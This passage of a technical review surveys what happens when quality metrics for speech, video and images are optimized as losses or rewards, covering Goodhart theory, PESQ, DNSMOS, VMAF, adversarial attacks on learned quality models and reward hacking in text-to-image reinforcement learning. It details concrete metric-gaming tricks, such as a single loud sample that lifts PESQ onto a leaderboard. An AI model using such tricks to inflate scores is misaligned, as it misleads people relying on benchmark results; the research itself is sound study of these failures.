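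*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a metric's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields items of only average quality. If the error is independent but light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, selection keeps improving quality.

They also proved that the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the KL divergence, doesn't necessarily prevent the failure. A model can get a large average reward by very occasionally producing a vastly overrated output. If it produces outputs scoring above some high threshold t with probability c/t, its average score rises by about c. When the scores are heavy-tailed, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the penalty becomes negligible even though quality doesn't improve.

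An upper limit on the reward prevents this failure, and several image scores have one. The super-resolution challenge, for example, limited NIQE's contribution to between 0 and 1. But a limit does not remove harmful directions like the one in the toy example, because quality can fall a long way before the score reaches its maximum.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a cautious rule for heavy-tailed errors, that selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than σ may do harm. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping at least the top 49%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is much too strict for the example in the table, where quality is still rising at a score that far fewer than 1% of images reach. The point at which selection becomes harmful depends on the distributions of both quality and error, which can't be determined from the correlation.

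Light tails don't guarantee that a metric is safe to optimize either. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from reward models for language were mostly consistent with light tails, but other researchers had seen quality fall when they optimized against such models. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors depend on quality.

In one example, quality follows a bell curve and the metric is exact except for images within one standard deviation of the average, which get normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the metric seems fair. Yet nearly all the highest scores go to these images, because an error of 6 is far more common than a true quality of 6. In another example, from Majka and El-Mhamdi, quality falls to its minimum as the score rises, and faster when the error's tail is lighter.

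An optimizer is also more likely to run into a metric's large errors when it can change more things. Chen and colleagues got bad holograms when they used CVVDP to optimize millions of pixel values directly. They then used the same metric to choose only 12 weights in a simple loss. These weights set how much errors counted in different colours and at different levels of detail. They ran 1,300 trials on five images and kept the best weights.

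In a study with 12 participants, the loss with these weights beat the same loss without them. The full version, which also has three flicker weights that people chose, won an average of 68% of comparisons with the next best loss. CVVDP had the same faults throughout, but the optimizer had much less opportunity to exploit them with only 12 weights to adjust.

### Good predictors and good training losses

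Ding and colleagues also ran an early large comparison of metrics as training losses. They trained 44 networks, one for each combination of 11 full-reference metrics and four tasks: denoising, deblurring, super-resolution and compression. Nine of the metrics had rank correlations above 0.9 with human ratings on LIVE. But when 25 people compared the networks' outputs in pairs, they rated the images from many of these metrics below those from mean absolute error, the average absolute difference between corresponding pixels.

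Ding and colleagues then checked whether each metric ranked the trained networks as viewers did. For nine of the 11 metrics, the rank correlation did not exceed 0.60 on any task. LPIPS and DISTS reached at least 0.78 on three of the four tasks. Optimization explains part of the disagreement, because in 43 of the 44 pairings of metric and task, the metric gave its best average score to the network trained on it.

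Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) described a more controlled test in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*. They built six versions of DISTS that used the same formula but took their features from different neural networks. One version had random weights in both the network and the formula, so it had learned nothing from images or ratings. They measured how well each version predicted human ratings on four databases covering traditional distortions, deblurring, super-resolution and texture.

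They then used each version to train SwinIR, a super-resolution network that enlarges images by a factor of four. They first trained SwinIR for 100,000 steps on pixel error alone, then for another 400,000 steps on the metric alone, the metric and pixel error, the metric and a discriminator, or all three. Four learned no-reference models scored the outputs, and the researchers converted the results to a scale from 1 to 100. The table gives the average over the four models. Outputs from training on pixel error alone scored 52.0, and the original photographs scored 64.4.

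| Network that supplies the features | Rank correlation with ratings | Metric alone | With pixel error | With discriminator | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.853 | 59.4 | 58.8 | 61.8 | 62.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 62.1 | 62.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.774 | 56.5 | 59.2 | 61.6 | 61.1 |
| Swin-T | 0.750 | 57.9 | 55.1 | 61.9 | 62.1 |
| CLIP-ViT | 0.701 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 62.0 | 60.8 |
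| VGG-16, random weights | 0.638 | 58.0 | 57.9 | 55.7 | 57.9 |

The random network was the worst predictor of ratings, but training on it alone produced better outputs than every version except the trained VGG-16. Its outputs were 3.6 points better than those from ResNet-50, the second-best predictor. CLIP-ViT predicted ratings better than the random network, but SwinIR did ten points worse when trained on CLIP-ViT alone than when trained on pixel error.

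Adding a discriminator made the choice of metric much less important. The five versions with trained networks then scored within half a point of one another, and the random version was about six points worse.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that how well a metric predicts ratings is only weakly linked to how well it guides training, especially with a discriminator. The table only partly supports the claim about discriminators. Across the six versions of the metric, the rank correlation between the two abilities is 0.20 with the metric alone, 0.43 with pixel error added, 0.31 with a discriminator added, and 0.89 with both. These figures are imprecise because there are only six versions and some are almost tied. VGG-16, the best predictor of ratings, ranked first or second as a loss in three of the four settings.

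A more serious limitation is that no people judged the outputs. Four models scored them instead, but these are also quality metrics being applied to optimized outputs, and they sometimes disagreed sharply. When SwinIR was trained on CLIP-ViT with pixel error, LIQE scored its outputs highest of the six versions, while MANIQA scored them lowest. The experiment also used only one super-resolution network.

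The random network probably succeeded because it compared the output with the original image, and even a crude measure of distance can pull the output towards a known target. A no-reference metric has no such target, so there is little reason to expect one that predicts quality poorly to make a good loss.

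## What happened when systems were tuned or trained on hand-built metrics

Most of the detailed experiments concern full-reference metrics for speech and video. Several systems raised their scores without restoring the original, and in some cases people disliked the results.

### A speech network trained on PESQ

Engineers developed PESQ to assess telephone systems, and the International Telecommunication Union standardized it in 2001. The union has since withdrawn it in favour of POLQA, but PESQ remains the standard quality metric in research on removing noise from speech. The algorithm first matches the original and processed recordings in loudness and timing. It then converts both to a representation modelled on human hearing, adds up the differences over time and frequency, and maps the total to the scale of mean opinion scores.

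De Oliveira and colleagues trained three versions of a network with about 30 million parameters on noisy English speech. One version minimized squared error. The second, named the PESQetarian, maximized a differentiable approximation of PESQ. The third maximized PESQ while distorting the signal as much as possible, which they hoped would expose loopholes in the metric. For each version, they kept the checkpoint with the best PESQ on separate validation recordings.

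The table shows the first two versions' average results on the test recordings. SI-SDR measures the strength of the clean speech relative to everything else in the output, ESTOI estimates intelligibility, and the word error rate comes from a speech recognizer. Higher is better for every metric except the word error rate.

| | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR (dB) | ESTOI | DNSMOS | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
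| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 | 0.79 | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 | 0.87 | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| Trained on PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 | 0.84 | 2.06 | 8.5% |

A PESQ of 3.82 would have counted as state of the art on this benchmark, but POLQA, which has the same purpose as PESQ, scored the output far below the noisy input. The POLQA averages cover only about 56% of the recordings, because the rest did not meet requirements such as three seconds of active speech. The speech itself was still largely intact, since the recognizer transcribed almost as many words correctly as before.

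Ten audio experts then rated ten random test recordings on a scale from 0 to 100. They heard five unlabelled versions of each: clean, noisy and the outputs of the three networks. They rated the network trained on squared error highest of the three and the other two below the noisy input. The PESQetarian came last, probably because it added high-pitched artifacts.

The listening test was small, with ten listeners and ten recordings, but scores from POLQA and DNSMOS, which were not used in training, support the same conclusion. De Oliveira and colleagues caution that the loopholes a network exploits depend on the loss weights and on its random starting values. A network from another training run might exploit a different loophole or none.

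### How one loud sample raises PESQ

The network that maximized both PESQ and distortion put a very loud click at the start of its recordings. The click made everything after it inaudible, so the researchers cut the first half second before the listening test.

They then tried the click without any network. They replaced the first sample of each noisy test recording with the value 666 (samples in the usual audio format lie between −1 and 1) and left the rest unchanged. Average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, enough for fourth place on the benchmark's public leaderboard in June 2024, although all the noise was still there.

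The flaw is in the loudness matching. PESQ estimates a recording's power by adding up the squares of its samples, and a single huge sample can dominate this sum. For example, ignoring the filter PESQ applies first, the squares in four seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second, with a typical amplitude of 0.05, add up to 160. The click alone adds 666², or 443,556. The estimated power is then nearly 2,800 times too high, so PESQ turns the recording down by a factor of about 53 and severely underestimates the disturbance.

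PESQ does not count the click itself, because it analyses sound in short overlapping windows that fade in from zero and so multiplies the first sample by zero. The official guidelines recommend at least half a second of silence at the start of a recording, but the software returns a score even without it.

De Oliveira and colleagues repaired the differentiable version of PESQ by replacing the sum of squares with the 85th percentile of the squared samples, multiplied by the number of samples. The click then had almost no effect, because one extreme value among 64,000 hardly changes a percentile. The repaired version still had a linear correlation of 0.973 with the official PESQ on the test set.

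The repair changes only how PESQ estimates loudness, so it left open the loophole used by the PESQetarian, which had got its score with high-pitched artifacts instead of a click. To see how much could go wrong without a click, the researchers optimized the samples of six noisy recordings directly, holding only a few hundred at each end fixed. After 25,000 steps, average PESQ had risen from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA had fallen from 3.46 to 2.73 and SI-SDR from 8.5 to 0.5 decibels. The researchers heard distortion, and some of the noise was louder than before.

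The clean recording was available throughout, but it influenced the optimization only through PESQ. Errors that PESQ can't detect therefore went uncorrected, and artifacts that happened to raise the score grew. For some recordings, the official PESQ eventually began to fall while the differentiable approximation kept improving, because the optimization was by then exploiting small differences between the two programs. The same could happen with the differentiable stand-in for NIQE that SamsungAICamera used in the super-resolution challenge.

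Listeners sometimes rate speech from a network tuned on a metric above the original noisy recordings. *Boosting Objective Scores of a Speech Enhancement Model by MetricGAN Post-processing* (2020) describes a network fine-tuned with MetricGAN, a method in which a second network learns to predict a metric such as PESQ and the first trains to improve the predicted score. In a public challenge, judges gave its output an average of 3.21, compared with 3.01 for the noisy recordings and 3.03 for a baseline system. The ratings don't include the network's output from before fine-tuning, so the gain may have come entirely from its earlier training.

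### DNSMOS and other speech metrics without an original

Unlike PESQ, DNSMOS is a no-reference metric. It is also a learned quality model, a neural network trained on listeners' ratings.

*Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task* (Leglaive, Fraticelli et al., 2024) reports on a competition to remove noise from recordings of real conversations. A University of Sheffield team trained its system against a discriminator that had learned to predict DNSMOS. The system's best version scored 3.56 on DNSMOS, compared with 3.07 for the next-best team and 2.84 for the unprocessed recordings. Thirty-two listeners then rated four of the systems and the unprocessed recordings, and the Sheffield system came last.

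The organizers also ran the systems on simulated conversations, for which they had the clean speech. The Sheffield system scored 3.53 on DNSMOS, while the clean speech scored only 2.91. The clean speech may have scored lower partly because volunteers had recorded it, and the recordings were not always of good quality. But recording quality can't explain why pure white noise scored 2.22. Leglaive and colleagues suspect that DNSMOS becomes unreliable on signals far from its training data.

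PESQ did better in this competition, ranking the systems on the simulated conversations in an order consistent with the listeners' ratings. A metric that is easy to exploit can therefore still be useful for checking systems trained on something else. The system that listeners liked best also used a network that imitated PESQ or DNSMOS, but as one part of a larger training procedure.

Close, Hain and Goetze, three members of the Sheffield team, followed up with *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks* (2024), which de Oliveira and colleagues cite as a parallel to their own study. Close and colleagues built their own no-reference predictor rather than training on DNSMOS itself. Its rank correlation with listeners' ratings averaged 0.91 over three test sets. They then trained a noise-removal network on a mixture of this predictor's score and the error relative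 to clean speech.

When the predictor was the only target, the network produced meaningless sound that scored 0.88 out of 1, while clean speech scored 0.67. Networks trained with the predictor as only part of the target removed noise, but they also inserted a speech-like sound into the first half second of a recording. This sound became more prominent as the predictor's weight increased. Close and colleagues think the predictor had learned to associate it with high quality.

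In the listening test, 16 people rated the network trained without the predictor 4.42 out of 5 on average, and the network trained with the predictor at a weight of 10% 4.25. The average fell to 3.63 at a weight of 50%, slightly below the 3.67 for the noisy recordings, but was 3.94 at 90%. Each average covers only three recordings, so the order of the 50% and 90% networks means little.

Exploiting a metric can also leave the sound practically unchanged. In *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026) took the finished output of seven noise-removal systems and adjusted the waveforms to raise the scores from four learned quality predictors at once, including DNSMOS, while penalizing large departures from the starting waveform. All four scores rose for every system. For one system, even the milder setting raised DNSMOS from 2.96 to 3.45 and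 another predictor, NISQA, from 3.11 to 4.42. The score from a fifth predictor, which they had not optimized for, changed by at most 0.03.

Eleven listeners compared the optimized versions of two systems with the originals and heard no improvement. Statistical tests indicated that quality changed, for better or worse, by no more than 1.8 to 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the version. The optimization would still have moved one system from fifth to third place in the challenge the systems came from.

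### Why contrast raises VMAF

Netflix developed VMAF, a full-reference metric, to measure how compression and resizing affect films and television programmes. VMAF computes two hand-built image metrics, VIF and DLM, and a measure of motion. A support vector regression trained on viewers' ratings then combines these features into one score. People designed the features, so VMAF counts as hand-built in the same sense as BRISQUE.

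VIF estimates how much of the information in the original a viewer could still extract from the processed picture. Li (2020), in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, gives the formula that VMAF applies at each of four scales:

$$\mathrm{VIF}=\frac{\sum_i \log_2\left(1+\dfrac{g_i^2\,s_i^2\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_{v,i}^2+\sigma_N^2}\right)}{\sum_i \log_2\left(1+\dfrac{s_i^2\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_N^2}\right)}.$$

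Here s_i²σ_u² is the variance of the original around location i, and σ_N² stands for noise in the human visual system. The gain g_i is how strongly the original's local detail appears in the processed picture, and σ_v,i² is the variance that the gain doesn't account for.

A perfect copy has a gain of 1 and no unexplained variance, so its VIF is 1. Blur and compression push the gain below 1. Multiplying the contrast by 1.5 raises the gain to 1.5 and still leaves no unexplained variance, so VIF exceeds 1. For example, if the original's variance is ten times that of the visual noise, VIF is log₂(23.5)/log₂(11), or about 1.32. DLM can also exceed 1 because it has a separate rule for contrast enhancement.

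VMAF can score an altered image higher than a perfect copy, whereas full-reference metrics normally give a perfect copy their top score. On the normal scale, the software caps scores at 100. A still image compared with itself scores only 97.4 because VMAF's motion feature is zero, but a copy with stronger contrast can reach 100.

Viewers often like a moderate increase in contrast, so a metric that rewards contrast is not necessarily wrong. But Li, who works at Netflix, accepts that VMAF overestimates quality when people overuse contrast enhancement.

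Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019), in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, showed how a competitor in a comparison of video encoders could raise its VMAF score by filtering the video. They searched automatically for settings of two common filters, histogram equalization and sharpening, that raised VMAF with little loss of SSIM. On a time-lapse video of a bay, histogram equalization, which spreads out the brightness values, raised VMAF from 68 to 74 while SSIM fell from 0.88 to 0.86. On a video of a running crowd, sharpening didn't raise VMAF at all. They tested only four videos and collected no ratings from viewers.

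Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test that included viewers, reported in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*. They assembled 618 full-HD videos and used a genetic algorithm to tune filters for a high VMAF. The most effective filter, which equalizes brightness separately in small areas, raised the score by a median of 50% and a maximum of 219%. They then showed 114 people pairs of videos from a set of six scenes. When the original was paired with a filtered version, viewers chose the original 58% of the time, although filtering had raised VMAF by an average of 46%.

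Filters that raised VMAF by similar amounts got very different responses from viewers. A tone-mapping filter, which compresses the range of brightness, raised VMAF by an average of 37 points, and viewers liked its videos best, even compared with the originals. A combination of brightness correction and sharpening raised VMAF by 35 points, but viewers liked those videos least. The experiment used only six scenes, so the exact order of the filters may not hold for other videos.

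### The NEG version and its limits

In July 2020, Netflix added a variant of VMAF called NEG, for "no enhancement gain". It limits the gain g in VIF to 1 and puts a similar limit on DLM, so raising contrast above the original's adds nothing to the score. Li tested it on the first frame of Akiyo, a standard test video. The table shows his scores, which are not capped at 100. The last row comes from an encoder mode that Google added to raise VMAF, partly by processing the picture before compression.

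| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram equalization | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed normally | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed in the VMAF-tuned mode | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The two versions rank the compressed frames differently, but when Li tested them on two video collections, their correlations with viewers' ratings were practically the same. The only distortions in those videos came from compression and resizing, so the comparison could not show that only one version rewards excessive contrast.

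Siniukov and colleagues found that processing can still raise the NEG score. When they applied brightness correction and sharpening to 22 videos before compressing them, NEG rose by 5.9% on average and by up to 23.6%, with a rise of more than 5% in 15 of the videos. This is likely because compression weakens fine detail and lowers the gain below 1, so sharpening beforehand can raise the gain without reaching the limit.

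Some of that rise could reflect a real improvement, since the sharpening may make up for detail lost in compression. Viewers rated the same pair of filters worst in the earlier comparison, but the settings there were tuned for ordinary VMAF. The researchers did not test separately whether people liked the videos with raised NEG scores.

Netflix released a new version of VMAF in 2026. Netflix's *VMAF v1* describes it as a response to known limitations of the old version. It still combines hand-built features using support vector regression. The NEG limits are now on by default, according to thenote.app's summary of the announcement, also titled *VMAF v1*.

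### A score of 305 out of 100

The filters in these experiments had only a few settings. In *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025) instead let an optimizer change every pixel, using a differentiable version of VMAF that did not cap scores at 100.

The first tests started from good images and limited how far each pixel could change. Changing each pixel by no more than one brightness level raised VMAF by up to 10 points. One image reached a VMAF score of 134 after changes that were hard to notice. The changes mostly strengthened edges by making bright pixels brighter and dark ones darker.

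They then repeated the recovery test of Ding and colleagues, starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels to match an original according to VMAF. When they stopped at a score of 100, the picture was still very poor. They let the optimization continue until the score stopped rising, at 304.93, which produced a picture noticeably closer to the original, though still flawed.

The picture with a VMAF score of 305 looked better than the one with 100. VMAF failed by giving a perfect score of 100 to a picture that was nowhere near the original. The usual cut-off at 100 would not have helped, because improving the picture further would no longer have raised the score. No panel rated the images, but Kuznetsov and colleagues describe the one at 100 as drastically poor.

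Optimizing VMAF's VIF component alone recovered much of the original. Optimizing its DLM component alone recovered almost nothing and left artifacts that resemble the wavelets DLM is based on. Optimizing VMAF itself produced both kinds of error. A regression can learn to predict ratings well on ordinary videos without removing the weaknesses of the features it combines.

### VIF and HaarPSI, with viewers as judges

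The clearest mismatch between a hand-built image metric's scores and people's judgments comes from Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022), in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*. They trained a small network (32,707 weights) to alter a photograph just before JPEG compression so that the compressed image would score better. They did this separately for LPIPS, DISTS and two hand-built full-reference metrics, VIF and HaarPSI.

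The researchers then chose several photographs and asked 531 people to compare the compressed versions with and without the alteration. The table shows how often the altered version scored better on the metric and how often participants preferred it.

| Target metric | Metric preferred the altered version | People preferred the altered version |
|---|---|---|
| VIF | 76.3% | 1.3% |
| HaarPSI | 57.5% | 17.9% |
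| DISTS | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| LPIPS | 90.0% | 32.2% |

People preferred the unaltered version for all four metrics, most strongly for VIF. The study used hand-picked photographs, so the exact percentages could differ for a random sample. In its tests, PSNR and SSIM were the best at detecting the manipulation, since both usually fell when one of the other metrics rose.

VIF did poorly here but well in the recovery test, perhaps because the two experiments started from opposite ends of the quality scale. From random noise, the most effective way to raise VIF may be to restore the original's structure. A good photograph already has that structure, so the remaining way to raise the score is to exaggerate detail and contrast, for which VIF has no upper limit. If this explanation is right, a metric that guides early training well could still do harm near the end.

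### NIQE in a GAN

Kancharla and Channappayya (2019), in *Quality Aware Generative Adversarial Networks*, used NIQE in training a generator that makes pictures from scratch. They added a NIQE-based term to the discriminator's loss in WGAN-GP, an established kind of GAN. In a separate version, they used an SSIM-based term.

The NIQE term did not score the generated pictures. For any picture, one can calculate how much the discriminator's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These numbers form a map of the same size as the picture, called the discriminator's gradient. Kancharla and Channappayya observed that such maps have regular statistics for natural photographs, much as the photographs themselves do. They fitted a NIQE-style model to the maps of undistorted photographs and penalized the discriminator when its maps departed from that model:

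$$L_D = L_{\text{WGAN-GP}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[D_{\text{NIQE}}\big(\nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x})\big)\right],\qquad \lambda=0.1.$$

Here D is the discriminator, x̂ is a blend of a real and a generated picture, and D_NIQE is the NIQE distance applied to the gradient map. NIQE affected the generator only indirectly, through what the discriminator learned. The generator was not rewarded for pictures with low NIQE scores, so training did not directly push it to exploit NIQE.

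Kancharla and Channappayya judged the results by FID, where lower is better, and by the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognizes each picture confidently and finds many kinds of object across the whole set. On small pictures of animals and vehicles, FID was 12.5, compared with 40.2 for plain WGAN-GP. On faces, it was 6.5, compared with 12.9. But the Inception Score on the animal and vehicle pictures barely differed, at 7.87 compared with 7.86. The researchers suggest that these pictures, at 32 by 32 pixels, were too small to estimate NIQE's statistics well.

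They also added the term to PGGAN and trained it on larger face images. Its FID fell from 62.9 to 47.3, but the SSIM version reached a lower 40.8. These figures come from only 6,000 training steps, so they may reflect faster learning more than a better final result. On the smaller faces, the SSIM and NIQE versions had nearly the same FID. The improvement may therefore come less from natural scene statistics than from the stabilizing effect of an extra constraint on the discriminator.

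The evaluation relied on FID, the Inception Score and sample pictures, with no ratings from a panel. Training used NIQE and neither of these scores, so the gains in FID are not just improvements on the metric being optimized, but they don't establish that people would have preferred the pictures.

### Direct training on NIQE, BRISQUE, sharpness or colour

The hand-built metrics that gave the worst results when optimized, as judged by listeners or viewers, were PESQ, VMAF, VIF and HaarPSI, all of which are full-reference. DNSMOS is a no-reference metric, but it is learned rather than hand-built. None of these experiments asked people to rate images from a generator trained directly on NIQE, BRISQUE or a sharpness score.

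Each of the closest cases in earlier sections falls short in a different way. The PIRM teams did not report training on the NIQE-based index. SamsungAICamera trained on NIQE, but together with five other metrics and for a contest decided by a formula. Mattiussi used a mathematical model instead of human readers.

Colour scores present a similar risk. UCIQE, a hand-built no-reference metric for underwater photographs, is a weighted sum of the variation in colour strength, the contrast in brightness and the average saturation. UIQM, another underwater metric, combines colourfulness, sharpness and contrast. Underwater photographs are often hazy and tinted blue or green, so raising these quantities can improve them at first. But UCIQE doesn't measure whether the colours are correct, so a network trained to maximize it could keep increasing saturation and contrast even after a diver would no longer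 recognize the scene.

A developer can't find that point from the formulas alone. VMAF also rewards contrast, and viewers liked one of the filters that raised it and disliked another. To find out which filter a network resembles, its developers would need people to compare its output with output from the same network trained without the metric.

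## Whether learned quality models withstand optimization better

Developers who distrust NIQE or BRISQUE usually switch to a learned quality model such as MUSIQ or CLIP-IQA. Learned models are often better at judging existing images, as MUSIQ's large lead over NIQE on super-resolved pairs showed. But DNSMOS is also a learned model, and the speech system trained to raise its score came last in listening tests. Researchers have tested learned image metrics by making small deliberate changes to pictures and by training generators on the scores.

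### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer. If the network recognizes objects, it hardly matters whether the alteration is visible, because a slightly noisy picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. But visible noise makes a picture worse, so a change in a quality metric's score may be correct. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, therefore had people check that the alterations were invisible.

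They tested the hand-built BRISQUE and three learned models. CORNIA learns a collection of typical image patches, Ma19 is a small network trained on pairs of damaged images, and UNIQUE is a larger network trained on six databases of human ratings. For a starting image x₀, an algorithm searched for an altered image x that maximized

$$-D(x,x_0)+\lambda\,\big(f_w(x)-f(x_0)\big)^2,$$

where D is a full-reference distance, f_w is the metric's score and f(x₀) is the mean opinion score of the starting image. The first term keeps the two images similar. The second grows as the metric's score moves away from the human rating in either direction, and λ sets the balance between them.

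The researchers started from 12 damaged photographs in LIVE and tried 32 values of λ with each of four distances. Fifteen viewers saw each altered image and its starting image for one second apiece and judged whether the two images differed. The researchers kept the alteration that changed the score most among those that viewers failed to notice 75% of the time. Nearly all the pixel changes were smaller than 4 levels out of 255.

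The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings, first for the 12 starting images and then for those images together with their 12 altered copies. The ranges cover the four distances.

| Model | Starting images | With altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE (hand-built) | 0.92 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| CORNIA | 0.97 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Ma19 | above 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| UNIQUE | 0.93 | −0.18 to −0.10 |

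Half the images in the last column are the unaltered ones, which every model ranked well. A correlation near zero over all 24 images therefore suggests that the models ranked the altered copies in roughly reverse order.

UNIQUE, the most modern of the four, did worst. Its scores also changed the most relative to the largest possible change, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its many weights let it overfit the rating databases. By the same measure, BRISQUE was more stable than CORNIA and Ma19 with two of the distances and less stable with the other two. Twelve photographs are too few to rank the models reliably, but the experiment gives no reason to think either hand-built or learned metrics are safe as a class.

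Invisible alterations don't harm the picture, so these failures matter mostly to someone who wants to cheat a ranking. In a simpler test from the same study, closer to what a generator's developer would do, the researchers dropped the distance term and maximized only the score. Pictures with obvious, annoying distortions then scored higher on all four metrics.

An image altered to mislead one model rarely misled another. Of the 48 correlations the researchers computed for such mismatched pairs, 43 stayed above 0.8, and the lowest was 0.61. A held-out metric can therefore reveal this kind of exploitation, as the fifth speech predictor did when Ochiai and colleagues raised the scores of four others.

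### A benchmark of 15 learned metrics

Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*. They used nine attacks designed to raise the scores of 13 image metrics and two video metrics. All 15 metrics are neural networks, so the results don't show whether hand-built metrics such as NIQE and BRISQUE would have held up better. The researchers estimated visible damage with SSIM, PSNR and squared error, not human ratings.

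Four of the attacks follow the metric's gradient separately for each image, in one or more steps, and limit how much any pixel may change. Two more try to hide the changes by concentrating them in textured areas or by holding the squared error fixed. The other three look for a single pattern that raises the score of any image. A generator could learn to add such a pattern to everything it makes.

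Antsiferova and colleagues rescaled the metrics so that unattacked images scored between 0 and 1, then measured the average gain in score. They also measured how far each attack shifted the whole distribution of scores. In the table, a larger shift means a more successful attack, and a negative shift means scores fell.

| Metric | Average gain, all attacks | Shift from a universal pattern | Shift from repeated gradient steps |
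|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.10 | −0.39 | 1.40 |
| NIMA | 0.17 | −0.02 | 1.20 |
| RankIQA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 1.06 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 0.52 | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| FPR | 2.59 | 1.71 | 3.34 |

Every metric was vulnerable to some extent. FPR, which tries to estimate the features of the missing original, was by far the most vulnerable, and its scores rose by an average of more than twice the normal range. Antsiferova and colleagues single out MANIQA, MetaIQA, NIMA, RankIQA and the video metric MDTVSFA as the most resistant. Robust metrics often crop or resize the image before scoring it. These figures are from 2023, and the benchmark's website still accepts new metrics.

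MANIQA's first place depends on the mix of attacks. It resisted universal patterns extremely well but came 12th of 15 against repeated gradient steps, where CLIP-IQA came first. The gradient-step ranking matters more to a developer who plans to use a metric in a training loss. PaQ-2-PiQ matched human judgments best on super-resolved pairs but had the fifth-largest average score gain under attack, so accuracy on existing images is a poor guide to robustness.

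### CLIP-IQA as a reward

CLIP-IQA's good result against gradient attacks did not carry over to training. In *FinPercep-RM*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) tuned three diffusion-based super-resolution models, DiffBIR, SeeSR and DiT4SR, to raise their CLIP-IQA scores by passing the metric's gradient back to the generator. They tested each tuned model on four sets of real photographs, giving 12 combinations of model and test set.

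CLIP-IQA rose in all 12 cases. MUSIQ, MANIQA and LIQE, three learned metrics not used in training, fell in all 12. LPIPS, which needs an original image for comparison, got worse in all six cases where one was available. The table averages the published scores, and its last column is for a replacement reward that Liu and colleagues designed.

| Metric | Before tuning | Tuned on CLIP-IQA | Tuned on FinPercep-RM |
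|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA (higher is better) | 0.569 | 0.585 | 0.584 |
| MUSIQ (higher is better) | 68.5 | 67.3 | 70.6 |
| MANIQA (higher is better) | 0.630 | 0.613 | 0.655 |
| LIQE (higher is better) | 4.07 | 3.94 | 4.32 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.350 | 0.364 | 0.329 |

The losses are small, about 1.2 points on MUSIQ's 100-point scale, but they are consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Liu and colleagues also show examples with local artifacts and an unrealistic, painted look. They did not ask people to compare the models before and after tuning on CLIP-IQA, so the evidence of harm is limited to scores on other metrics and those examples.

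Reinforcement learning never uses the metric's gradient, but it lowered other quality scores more than the gradient method did when Liu and colleagues tried two versions on DiT4SR. DPO learns from pairs of outputs in which one scored higher, and GRPO compares each output's reward with the average of its group. On the test set used for this comparison, LIQE fell from 4.36 to 4.23 with the gradient method, 4.12 with DPO and 4.06 with GRPO. MANIQA also fell least with the gradient method and most with GRPO. Both reinforcement learning methods raised CLIP-IQA slightly more than the gradient method did, so they may have optimized it harder.

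Liu and colleagues blame CLIP-IQA's use of a single score for the whole picture, which a small patch of false texture barely affects. Their replacement, FinPercep-RM, starts from CLIP-IQA and adds a second part that maps likely defects. The map modifies the features from which the network computes its overall score, so a local defect can influence that score.

The quality model was trained on 30,000 images made by pasting regions of super-resolved pictures into the original photographs. The target defect map for each image was computed from differences in pixels and neural-network features. The model also had to score the original above the mixture, and the mixture above the fully super-resolved picture. This procedure uses no new human ratings, but it assumes that the original always looks best. The complete reward made the generator's training unstable at first, so the generator is trained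 with plain CLIP-IQA before moving to stricter versions in stages.

Tuning on the new reward improved all five average scores. When people compared DiT4SR tuned this way with the untuned version, they chose the tuned one 78.9% of the time for realism and 76.8% for fidelity. This is good evidence that the whole procedure improves the pictures, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the defect map, because viewers did not see the version tuned on CLIP-IQA.

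### Artifacts in text-to-image training

A text-to-image model is less constrained than a super-resolution model because its input is a sentence rather than a small image. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro on several rewards and compared the side effects. The rewards included HPS, a network trained on human preferences between images; an object detector, used to check whether the things named in the prompt are in the picture; and ORM, a vision-language model used to judge whether the image and prompt match.

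Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colours and began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The object detector and ORM led to simpler scenes centred on the named objects. Combining HPS with the object detector gave steadier progress, but the pictures remained oversaturated. Under every reward, the generator produced structural errors such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

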